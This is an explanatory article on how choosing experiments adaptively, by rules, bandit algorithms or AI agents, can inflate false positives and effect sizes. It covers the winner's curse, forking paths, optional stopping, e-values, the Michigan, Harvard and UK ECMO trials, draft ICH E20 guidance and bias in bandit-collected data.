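# Can Findings Be Trusted When an Algorithm Chose the Experiments?

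## How choosing experiments by their results can mislead

Adaptive selection means choosing the next experiment based on earlier results. The selector is the rule, algorithm or AI agent that makes the choice. It can be a simple instruction to give the next patient whichever treatment has done better so far, or a language model that reads one day's results and writes the code for the next day's runs. Clinical trials, website tests, robot laboratories and AI systems that do machine-learning research all use selectors. A good selector saves effort by running fewer experiments on options that already look poor. It can also make findings harder to judge, because the results that guided the search are often also used as evidence that it succeeded.

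Suppose an algorithm tests 20 treatments, each on 100 patients with 100 untreated patients for comparison, and reports the treatment with the best result. If none of the treatments works, chance will still make some appear to help and others appear to harm, and the algorithm will report the one that appears to help most. A reader who sees only that result cannot distinguish it from the result of one careful trial of one promising treatment.

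Three things can go wrong in this kind of search. The selector may collect data adaptively, so that the amount of data on an option depends on how lucky its early results were. The analyst may choose one of many defensible analyses after seeing the data. The report may leave out every option except the winner. These faults often occur together, but they differ in size and need different remedies.

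### The vocabulary of a test

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant, or positive, when its p-value is below 0.05. The false positive rate is the share of tests of non-existent effects that come out positive, and the 0.05 threshold is meant to hold it at 5%. Patra and Jha (2026) stress in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that this guarantee holds only if the researchers collected and analysed the data in the way the test assumes, for instance without checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good-looking result.

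Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, and researchers commonly plan for 80%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. It is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the share of tests of non-existent effects that come out positive. In the search through 20 useless treatments, the false positive rate is still 5%, but every positive result is wrong.

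### Reporting only the winner

Each of the 20 useless treatments has a 95% chance of correctly getting a negative result. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 0.64, and the expected number of false positives is 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 treatments would need p < 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any error. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 20 outcomes, three of them with real effects. Uncorrected testing found an average of 2.4 of the three, with a false discovery rate of 22%. Bonferroni lowered that rate to 2% but found only 1.3 real effects, and Benjamini–Hochberg found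 1.5 at a rate of 4%. Both corrections therefore miss more real effects. They also require knowing how many tests were run, which readers can't learn from a report of only the winning treatment.

The winner will also tend to look better than it is. Every estimate is the true value plus some luck, good or bad, and the highest estimate usually has more good luck than most. This is called the winner's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it in decision analysis, where people choose the alternative with the highest estimated value. The paper's title is a common name for the effect wherever a search maximises a score.

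The size of the exaggeration is easy to compute when the options are equally good. Measure it in standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance error in one estimate. If the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the best of N estimates exceeds the truth on average by

N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. For three options this comes to 0.85 standard errors, for 20 to about 1.9, and for 150 to about 2.65. In the search above, if patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each comparison of 100 with 100 has a standard error of about 0.14. The best of the 20 useless treatments will then appear to help by about 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.2 that researchers by convention call a small effect.

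The exaggeration grows slowly with N, as searching seven times as many options adds only about 0.75 standard errors. Collecting more data per option helps much more, because four times as many patients halve the standard error and with it the exaggeration.

Real differences between the options also weaken the curse, because the winner is then more often the best option. The 2006 paper overstated how fast this happens, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected its figures for three options. With true values one standard error apart, the selector picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first published. At a separation of three standard errors, the overestimate is only 0.07. The curse is close to its worst in a search among nearly equal options, such as small variations on one method.

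A significance threshold produces the same distortion even when experiments aren't competing with each other. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 experiments with a true effect of 1.0 and power of 78%. The average measured effect among those that reached p ≤ 0.05 was 1.14, because the threshold excluded experiments that happened to measure a small effect. The exaggeration is greater when power is lower, because an experiment then reaches significance only if chance makes its measured effect much larger than the true one.

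One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards the group average. In the simplest model, each estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its distance from that average, where τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the options hardly differ, τ² is close to zero and the winner's lead nearly disappears. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates τ² from the whole set of results, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that Smith and Winkler already used it. Like the corrections for multiple tests, shrinkage needs the losers' results as well as the winner's.

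### Many defensible analyses

A researcher can run a single test and still have a multiple-testing problem. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish two practices that critics often treat as one. The first is fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. In the second, the researcher runs one test but chooses it after looking at the data, and different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test. They write the preregistered case, in which the analysis is fixed beforehand, as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. They write the forking-paths case as T(y; φ(y)) because the choices depend on the data.

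Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it is about health care or about the military. The theory predicts that context matters. An effect only among men would fit the theory, perhaps because men are more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, perhaps because women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to split a seven-point scale of party identification and what to do with independents. Each of these decisions can seem obvious after the researcher has seen the data.

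Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher looks at the averages, sees a stronger pattern among men, and tests only the men. The researcher runs one test but would have tested the women had their pattern been stronger, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, nearly twice the stated 5%. The rate rises further when there are more such choices, but nobody can say exactly how far, because that depends on what the researcher would have done had the data been different. For this reason, *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), Gelman's comment on a statement by the American Statistical Association, argues that one has to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data, as well as how many they ran.

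Researchers sometimes reply that a paper should report what they found, whatever they had expected. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, and write that much of their own best work came from hypotheses they could not have stated in advance. But they argue that the p-value then loses its meaning, because it measures how often such a result would turn up if there were no real effect, and researchers who give this reply concede that different data would have led them to a different test.

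It is hard to measure how much of this flexibility ends up in the literature. Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan before anyone knows the results, provide a rough indication. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in psychology in which the first hypothesis came out positive in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of ordinary articles. Journals' preference for positive results may account for part of that gap, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of flexibility.

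It is easier to measure how often flexible choices in selection and analysis lead to false positives when an algorithm makes those choices than when a person does. If the selector and the analysis are both code, researchers can run them on thousands of simulated datasets that contain no effect and count the positives. Checking an AI agent this way takes a full run of the agent for each dataset, while the agent makes new analyses very easy to produce. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents that speed up analysis without new experiments can produce many plausible positives, and that the remedy is to design experiments that challenge the candidate hypotheses.

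### Data collected adaptively

The most common form of adaptive data collection is optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide when to stop. Patra and Jha simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. The experimenters tested the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, and stopped at the first p < 0.05. They declared an effect in 19.5% of the simulated trials by 100 pupils per group, and in 37.6% by the end. A single test at the end gave a false positive in 5.1%. The 100 looks raise the false positive rate less than 100 independent tests would, since each look reuses nearly all the data from the one before, but each still gives random variation another chance to push p below 0.05.

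Looking at results early is harmless if the significance thresholds allow for it. A trial with one planned look halfway through, at a threshold of about 0.005, and a final test at about 0.048 still has an overall false positive rate of 5%. Clinical trials have used such group-sequential designs for decades.

Because a p-value depends on the stopping rule, the same data can give different p-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a record of eight coin tosses: two heads, a tail, then five heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is the chance of seven or more heads in eight tosses, which is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, the p-value is the chance of such a run within eight tosses, which is 0.078. Only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and neither is correct if the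 person tossing the coin had no plan for when to stop.

Collecting data adaptively can distort averages as well as tests. If an algorithm drops an option after early results that were low by chance, it collects no more data to offset them, so that option's average is too low in expectation.

### How selection can help

A selector that is good at picking true hypotheses can also make discoveries more trustworthy, despite the errors that selection can introduce. This holds even when the statistical test stays the same.

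The reason is the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Colquhoun works through 1,000 tests with 80% power and a 5% threshold. If 100 of the hypotheses are true, the tests detect 80 of them. The 900 false hypotheses yield 45 false positives, so 36% of the 125 discoveries are false. If a good selector raises the share of true hypotheses to half, the tests detect 400 of the 500 true effects and produce 25 false positives, so about 6% of the discoveries are false.

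| True hypotheses among 1,000 tested | Real effects detected | False positives | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 25 | 6% |

With π for the true share, the general rule is

false discovery rate = 0.05 (1 − π) / [0.05 (1 − π) + power × π].

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used an equivalent formula to argue that most positive findings are likely to be wrong in fields that test many hypotheses with little preselection. His example is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and the usual significance threshold, only about 0.12% of the positive results would be real. If a selector cut the list to 100 variants and kept five of the ten, that share would rise to about 39%, but the search would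 miss the other five.

The selector can also make findings less reliable. If it follows false leads into areas with few real effects, the base rate falls and the first row of the table applies. If it favours effects too small for the experiment to detect reliably, power falls. At a base rate of 10%, lowering power from 80% to 20% raises the share of discoveries that are false from 36% to 69%.

The table also assumes that each false hypothesis still has only a 5% chance of a positive result after the selector has chosen it. This fails if the selector has already seen chance differences in the data that will be used for the test. Genetics has examples of both safe and unsafe selection. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* describes a program for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Before testing, the program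 discards genes with low average counts across all the samples. This is safe because, in a gene with no real difference, the overall average carries no information about the p-value. Filtering by the size of the difference between the groups is unsafe because the test measures that same difference. *Filtering, FDR and power* describes a published analysis in which such a filter lengthened a list of genes from 22 to 65, at a stated false discovery rate of 5%. When the researchers rechecked 33 of the genes by another method, 26 were confirmed, which puts the actual rate between 11% and 20%.

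### Why fresh data restore validity

The simplest way to meet that condition is to test the selected hypothesis on data not used to select it. Suppose a search names one hypothesis and one way of testing it, and new data come in afterwards. If the hypothesis is false, the new data have a 5% chance of yielding p < 0.05, however the search made its choice, because the same is true of every false hypothesis it could have named. The best of the 20 useless treatments has a 5% chance of passing a second trial, and its average estimated benefit in that trial is zero instead of 0.26.

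Repeating the test also greatly lowers the false discovery rate. If researchers retest the 125 discoveries from the middle row of the table with the same power and threshold, 64 of the 80 real effects and about two of the 45 false ones pass. The false share drops from 36% to about 3%, but this requires 125 more experiments and loses 16 real effects. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this kind of reasoning to answer Ioannidis, and also showed how necessary replication can be. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

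Using held-out data takes fewer resources than running a new experiment. The researcher sets aside part of the existing data and uses it only to check the result of the search. This protection is lost if the selector repeatedly consults the same validation set, because it is then searching on that set. Fresh data also give no protection if the researcher adjusts the hypothesis after seeing them, or repeats the confirmation until one attempt succeeds. Nor do they correct a faulty instrument or an unfair comparison, which will bias the second result in the same direction as the first.

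Gelman and Loken recommend this two-step pattern of open exploration followed by a preregistered replication, and describe a case in which it saved researchers from a mistake. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl had found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, they gathered a large new sample and fixed the analysis in advance. They estimated from the first result that the replication had over 99% power, but it gave p = 0.59. The power estimate was very likely inflated by the winner's curse, since it took the first study's effect at face value.

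### E-values: evidence as a bet

A separate confirmation is not always practical, because a selector may run for months with no natural point to stop and start again with new data. E-values are a measure of evidence suited to this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. Ramdas and Wang explain it as a bet in which a sceptic pays one dollar for a contract whose payout depends on the data. If there is no effect, the terms are fair or unfavourable to the sceptic. The payout is the e-value, and a large one is evidence against the claim of no effect.

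In the coin example, the sceptic bets before the first toss that the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Each toss multiplies the sceptic's money by the probability of the outcome under that guess divided by its probability for a fair coin, which is 1.5 for a head and 0.5 for a tail. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. After seven heads and one tail, the sceptic's starting dollar has become 1.5⁷ × 0.5 ≈ 8.5 dollars.

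The 5% level corresponds to a threshold of 20 dollars. If more than one in 20 sceptics turned a dollar into 20 by betting against fair coins, their average payout would exceed a dollar and the bets would not have been fair. Under a stronger theorem, Ville's inequality, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 dollars, however long the tossing continues, is at most 5%. The evidence of 8.5 falls short, but the experimenter may keep tossing, and three more heads in a row would bring the total to about 29. The 5% limit holds whether the original plan was eight tosses, five heads in a row, or nothing in particular.

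The sceptic may also change the bet as results come in, as long as the terms for each toss are fixed before that toss. E-values therefore suit adaptive selection. A second laboratory that starts an experiment *because* the first one looked promising can multiply its e-value by the first laboratory's, and the product is also an e-value. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the established methods for adaptive clinical trials, which statisticians derived in a different way, are formally equivalent to tests built on sequential e-values.

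In the reading-app simulation, the e-value test by Patra and Jha had a false positive rate of 2.2% over 100 looks, compared with 37.6% for the unadjusted p-value. However, the e-value test has less power. When the app had a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the e-value test detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while an ordinary test planned for that number would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value test detected the effect in 92% of trials.

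E-values also don't correct for picking a winner after seeing the results. Picking the 75% guess before the tosses was a fair bet, but picking 87.5% afterwards, because seven of the eight tosses were heads, would show a payout of 12.6 dollars that nobody could have won fairly. The same problem arises when a selector runs 20 experiments and reports the largest e-value. An e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can correct for this, but with 20 hypotheses it requires an e-value of 400 to accept a single discovery on its own. Like any correction, it also fails if the experimenter has removed the losing results from the record.

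## The newborn life-support trials: assigning patients by earlier outcomes

One of the best-known selectors in medicine was an urn of balls, used in a University of Michigan trial to assign treatments to newborns whose lungs were failing. *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the trial, which tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). ECMO pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen to it through a membrane and returns it, which gives the lungs time to recover. Bartlett's group had used ECMO on newborns for years and believed that it saved lives. Under standard care, which relied on mechanical ventilation, the infants in the trial had an estimated 80% risk of dying. An ordinary trial would have assigned about half of them to standard care.

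### The urn, patient by patient

The team assigned treatments using randomized play-the-winner, a rule the statisticians L. J. Wei and Stephen Durham had published in 1978. An urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. For each new patient, someone draws a ball, assigns that treatment and puts the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the patient survives, or for the other treatment if the patient dies.

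| Infant | ECMO balls | Standard-care balls | Chance of ECMO | Assigned to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | standard care | died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | ECMO | survived |
| 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 | 1 | 4/5 to 11/12 | ECMO | all survived |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 12/13 | ECMO | survived |

Eleven infants received ECMO and lived, and one received standard care and died. If the 80% mortality estimate was right, a trial with six infants in each group would have had, on average, about five deaths under standard care. Using the urn to assign treatment therefore probably saved several lives, but it left only one infant in the comparison group.

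### Twelve infants, four p-values

Suppose ECMO made no difference to any infant's outcome. The second infant would then have died on either treatment, and the other eleven would have lived. Only the assignments were random, and the urn's rules give the probability of each possible sequence. The actual sequence had probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 1/26, or 0.038.

Calculating a p-value also requires deciding which other results would have counted as at least as extreme as the observed one, and here more than one choice is defensible.

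| Results counted | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the urn and treat each infant as equally likely to be the one on standard care | 1/12 = 0.083 |
| Rerun the urn and count sequences in which all survivors had ECMO and the infant who died did not | 1/26 = 0.038 |
| Rerun the urn and count sequences with at least 11 survivors on ECMO | 2/39 = 0.051 |
| Rerun the urn, but consider only sequences with 11 infants on ECMO and one on standard care | 66/107 = 0.62 |

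Wei obtained the value 0.051 in *Exact two-sample permutation tests based on the randomized play-the-winner rule* (1988). It is larger than 0.038 because it also counts the sequence in which all twelve infants receive ECMO and one dies.

The value of 0.62, though surprising, follows from how the urn works. A death on ECMO would have added a ball for standard care, making further standard-care assignments more likely. If only one infant received standard care, that infant was therefore probably the one who died, even if the treatments were equally good. An analysis that treats the group sizes as fixed discards most of the evidence, because the split was lopsided partly in response to the outcomes. Begg (1990), in *On inferences from Wei's biased coin design for clinical trials*, and the statisticians whose replies appeared with it disagreed about which alternatives the analysis should count.

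The calculations that rerun the urn without fixing the group sizes are better justified, because they match the procedure the investigators used. But they give p-values of 0.038 and 0.051, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. This is a small example of the forking-paths problem, and the investigators could have avoided it by specifying the test statistic before the first infant entered the trial.

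In a Bayesian analysis, the urn's odds cancel out when one compares how well different survival rates explain the data, because those odds depended only on outcomes already seen. If every survival rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand for each treatment, independently, the probability that ECMO is better is 90/91, or about 99%. Someone who expected the two rates to be similar would get a lower probability, and such prior assumptions strongly affect the result because only one infant received standard care.

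Much of the case for ECMO came from outside the randomised comparison. If each infant had an 80% risk of death, the chance of eleven in a row surviving would be 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. For anyone who trusted the 80% figure, the infant on standard care added little evidence. But that figure came from earlier patients, and the next trial tested that kind of estimate.

### The Harvard and UK trials

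A group at Harvard used a simpler rule for assigning patients, which the statistician James Ware explained in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989). Infants had equal chances of receiving ECMO or standard care until four had died on one treatment. Later infants would then all receive the other treatment. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates with persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn* (O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues, 1989) reported that in the first stage, four of the ten infants given standard care died, and none of the nine given ECMO did. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and one died.

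The infants had met criteria that supposedly implied an 85% risk of death, yet six of the ten on standard care lived. If the risk had really been 85%, the chance of six or more surviving would have been well below 1%. If the Michigan infants had also faced a risk of about 40%, the chance of eleven straight survivals without any benefit from ECMO would be 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. That is still small, but nearly 200,000 times larger than the figure based on an 80% risk.

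An exact test on the 19 infants of the first stage gives a one-sided p-value of 0.054. Adding the 20 infants of the second stage, none of whom received standard care, lowers it to 0.011. The lower value therefore depends on the assumption that the later infants were no healthier than the earlier ones and received no better care.

The design also drew ethical criticism. Some statisticians thought it produced too little randomised evidence, while others, including Richard Royall, argued that the investigators already had good reason to believe ECMO worked and should not have randomised infants to standard care. The Harvard team had also sought consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO.

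In *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996) reported on 185 infants, whom it had assigned to ECMO or standard care in equal proportions throughout, whatever the earlier outcomes. Of the 93 infants assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to standard care. The relative risk of death was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77, p = 0.0005). The organisers stopped recruitment early on the advice of an independent committee that monitored the accumulating results.

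| Trial | Allocation | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths on standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Urn, updated after each infant | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, 1989 | Equal chances until four deaths on one treatment, then only the other | 1 of 29 | 4 of 10 |
| UK, 1996 | Equal throughout | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The Michigan team was right that ECMO saves lives. Survival on ECMO was 68% in the UK trial, compared with 100% in Michigan and 97% at Harvard. Luck in the small early trials may explain part of the gap, but the UK trial also included infants with a hole in the diaphragm, who often died on either treatment, and many of its infants had to travel to an ECMO centre. The UK estimate does not depend on assumptions about earlier patients, because both treatment groups entered the trial over the same period.

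### When the patients change during the trial

Adaptive allocation can bias a trial's results if patients' prospects change while the odds of assignment are changing. Later patients may be less ill, or staff may become better at caring for them. If later patients are also more likely to receive the new treatment, their better prospects will make it look more effective than it is.

Suppose a new treatment has no effect. Survival is 40% among the first 100 patients and 80% among the next 100, whichever treatment they receive. The selector splits the first 100 equally, but by chance, early results on an outcome it monitors favor the new treatment, so it gives that treatment to 90 of the second 100.

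| Patients | Survivors on new treatment | Survivors on standard care |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Next 100 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All 200 | 92 of 140 (66%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |

The treatments do equally well in each period, but the totals show a 19-point advantage for the new treatment. An ordinary two-sided test on the totals gives p ≈ 0.012. Recruiting more patients in the same pattern would make the false result look more certain.

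The US Food and Drug Administration has published *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators. The draft describes bias and false positives from time trends as perhaps the most concerning weakness of response-adaptive randomization, the general name for randomising patients with odds that depend on earlier outcomes. The risk is greater in long trials and where care is changing quickly, as in a new epidemic.

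One remedy is to stratify by period, comparing the treatments within each period and then combining the differences. In the example, both differences are zero, so the spurious advantage disappears. This works best if the odds change only a few times, because each period then has fixed odds and patients on both treatments. If the urn changes after every patient, no period with fixed odds has patients on both treatments.

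The E20 draft describes a stricter version for hypothesis tests, in which the odds change at one or a few planned points and the analyst combines the stages with weights fixed in advance. With two stages, the combined statistic is

Z = √w Z₁ + √(1 − w) Z₂,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the test statistics from the separate stages and w is the weight of the first. The results of the first stage may determine the odds in the second. But the second stage is then an ordinary randomised comparison with known odds, so if the treatment has no effect, Z₂ follows the same bell curve whatever happened before. The false positive rate therefore stays at its intended level. The price is that the fixed weights may fit the final numbers of patients badly, which wastes some information.

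A randomization test can handle assignment odds that change after every patient. The analyst keeps the patients in order, with their actual outcomes, and reruns the allocation rule thousands of times. The p-value is the share of reruns that show a treatment difference at least as large as the real one. The calculations for the Michigan urn were tests of this kind, small enough to do exactly. The test remains valid even if later patients are healthier, because every patient keeps the same position and outcome in each rerun.

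However, the test can have little power. In Michigan, even the most favourable sequence for those outcomes gave p = 0.038. Five deaths among six infants under standard care and none among six on ECMO would have given p = 0.008. The E20 draft also warns that a response-adaptive design using such tests may have less power than a trial with fixed assignment odds.

### Simulating the trial before it starts

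When a trial combines several kinds of adaptation, there may be no formula for its error rates. Planners can then simulate the trial many times with a treatment that has no effect and count the false positives. They can also simulate treatments with effects of various sizes to estimate the trial's power and how far its final estimates tend to be from the true effect.

The weak point of a simulation is the choice of scenarios. If patients' prospects never change in the simulation, it will show a low false positive rate even for a design that fails when they drift. Under the E20 draft, the scenarios should cover the plausible range of assumptions, with reasons for each, and the planners should compare their design with a well-understood benchmark such as a non-adaptive trial. They should report false positives, power, the expected number of patients, the bias of the estimates and the coverage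 of confidence intervals.

The Michigan urn was meant to favour the better treatment, but it would often produce an extreme split even when neither was better. If all twelve infants would have survived on either treatment, every split from 0–12 to 12–0 is equally likely. Four of those 13 splits put at least 11 infants on the same treatment, so this would happen in 31% of trials.

### What adaptive allocation gains and what it costs

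The ethical argument for assigning patients by earlier outcomes is that if early results favour one treatment, the next patient has reason to want better than even odds of getting it. William Thompson proposed a method along these lines in 1933. It is now known as Thompson sampling and became a standard method for online experiments. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace many debates over such methods since the 1930s and observe that papers on the subject can differ on how useful they are.

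The main reply is that unequal groups usually make the comparison less precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. At the UK trial's death rates, putting three infants on ECMO for every one on standard care would have led to about 72 expected deaths among the 185 infants, instead of 84. But a trial with that ratio would have needed about 253 infants to estimate the difference as precisely as the real trial did, with about 98 expected deaths.

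Unequal allocation still leads to fewer expected deaths when the comparison covers the same 253 infants. If the investigators had instead split 185 of them equally between the treatments and then given ECMO to the other 68, the expected deaths would have been about 106. But a trial with unequal allocation takes longer to reach an answer, and in the meantime infants outside the trial continue to receive the worse treatment. The calculation also assumes that the investigators favoured the better treatment from the start, whereas a real selector has to learn which one is better from early and noisy results.

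In trials of several treatments, adaptive allocation can increase the power of the comparisons that matter by moving patients from failing treatments to promising ones while keeping the comparison group large. It also has a drawback that a calculation of deaths leaves out. The E20 draft points out that a selector driven by efficacy may assign too few patients to a treatment that is slightly less effective but has a better overall balance of benefits and risks.

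### What regulators require

The FDA's November 2019 guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, permits adaptive designs and is not legally binding. In it, the FDA asks companies to control the chance of erroneous conclusions, estimate effects reliably, plan adaptations in advance and keep leaks of interim results from affecting how the trial is run. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, a summary for industry, says the guidance also describes the information companies should give the agency for its evaluation.

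The ICH endorsed the E20 draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that the council's assembly adopted one final guideline in June 2026, an annex on good clinical practice, so E20 was still a draft then. Until the ICH agrees on a final version, regional rules such as the FDA's 2019 guidance still apply.

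The E20 draft covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and it counts a design as adaptive only if the investigators planned the possible changes before the trial began. They must justify each adaptation and compare the design with simpler alternatives. An ordinary analysis is often inadequate. For example, the draft says that when a trial changes its size in response to the estimated effect, a test that ignores the adaptation can more than double the false positive rate. The draft also calls for main estimates with little or no bias, and it applies the same principles to Bayesian designs.

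For response-adaptive randomization, companies must specify the procedure in advance, choose an analysis that controls false positives and address time trends. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, should not help change the odds of being assigned each treatment while the trial runs. It should also limit what others can infer from those changes, because anyone who sees the odds move towards one treatment can tell that it is ahead. A doctor who knows this might enrol different patients, and no statistical correction can reliably undo the effect.

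The draft discourages an older form of play-the-winner that uses no chance. After a success, the next patient gets the same treatment, and after a failure, the other one. Anyone who knows the last outcome can predict the next assignment, and could hold back a very sick patient until the preferred treatment comes up. The Michigan urn still used chance, but by the twelfth infant the odds of being assigned to ECMO were 12 to 1.

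Industry groups have asked for changes to the draft ICH E20 guideline. One response, quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*, argues that many of the draft's considerations apply just as much to non-adaptive trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* includes requests for more worked examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials, which test several treatments under one continuing protocol.

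## Bandit algorithms that steer online experiments

Websites and online courses also use adaptive allocation, often with software that updates the odds after every user. Statisticians call such software a bandit algorithm, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between learning which machine pays best and playing the one that looks best so far. In an experiment, the machines are the options being tested, such as two versions of an advertisement, and the payout is an outcome such as a click. Many bandit algorithms are designed to minimise regret, the expected payout lost by not choosing the best option every time.

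The simplest bandit algorithm, the greedy algorithm, always picks the option with the highest average so far. A variant called ε-greedy does the same but picks at random in a small share ε of rounds. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each option's average and pick the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options with few observations. In the standard version, UCB1, it is √(2 log t / n), where t is the current round number and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option.

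### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the success rate of each option. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019) uses the example of a lesson that gives students either a video or a text hint and then checks whether they solve the next problem. The algorithm can start with Beta(1, 1) for both hints, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For each student, it draws one random success rate from each distribution and assigns the hint with the higher draw. A correct answer adds 1 to the first number in the assigned hint's distribution, and a wrong answer adds 1 to the second. The other hint's distribution stays the same.

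| After | Video | Text | Chance that the next student gets the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| Student 1: video, correct | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 2/3 |
| Student 2: text, wrong | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 5/6 |
| Student 3: video, wrong | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | 7/10 |

The probability that the algorithm chooses a hint equals the current probability that the hint is the better one. The algorithm is therefore more likely to give a student the hint that looks better, but it can still give the other one.

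### Why the averages come out too low

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that, under two conditions, the expected average of each option's data is at most its true mean. The first, Exploit, is that if the algorithm would choose an option given certain results, it would also choose it if that option's average were higher and everything else were the same. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, is that when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. When there are only two options, Exploit alone is enough to guarantee the result.

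Greedy, ε-greedy and common forms of UCB and Thompson sampling meet both conditions. The bias is zero only if the number of times the algorithm tries an option does not depend on that option's results.

Three observations are enough to show the effect. Suppose two options both have a true mean of 0, and each result has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm tries each option once, then tries the leader again. The higher of the first two results averages 0.56, and the lower averages −0.56. The leader's second result averages 0 because it is a fresh draw.

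| Option | Expected average after three tries |
|---|---|
| The one that led after the first round | (0.56 + 0)/2 = +0.28 |
| The one that trailed | −0.56 |
| Either one, if named before the experiment | (0.28 − 0.56)/2 = −0.14 |

An option named in advance has an even chance of leading after the first try. If it leads, it gets a second try, which dilutes its good luck. If it trails, it gets no second try, so its bad luck stays undiluted. The good and bad luck therefore no longer cancel, even though each result was an unbiased measurement.

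A longer experiment doesn't necessarily make the bias negligible. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two equally good options that splits the first half of its users equally, then sends 90% of the second half to the leader. For an option specified in advance, the bias works out to about 0.19 times the standard error under an equal split. Both shrink at the same rate as users are added, so the ratio is the same for a thousand users as for a million.

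### Sampling, stopping and choosing

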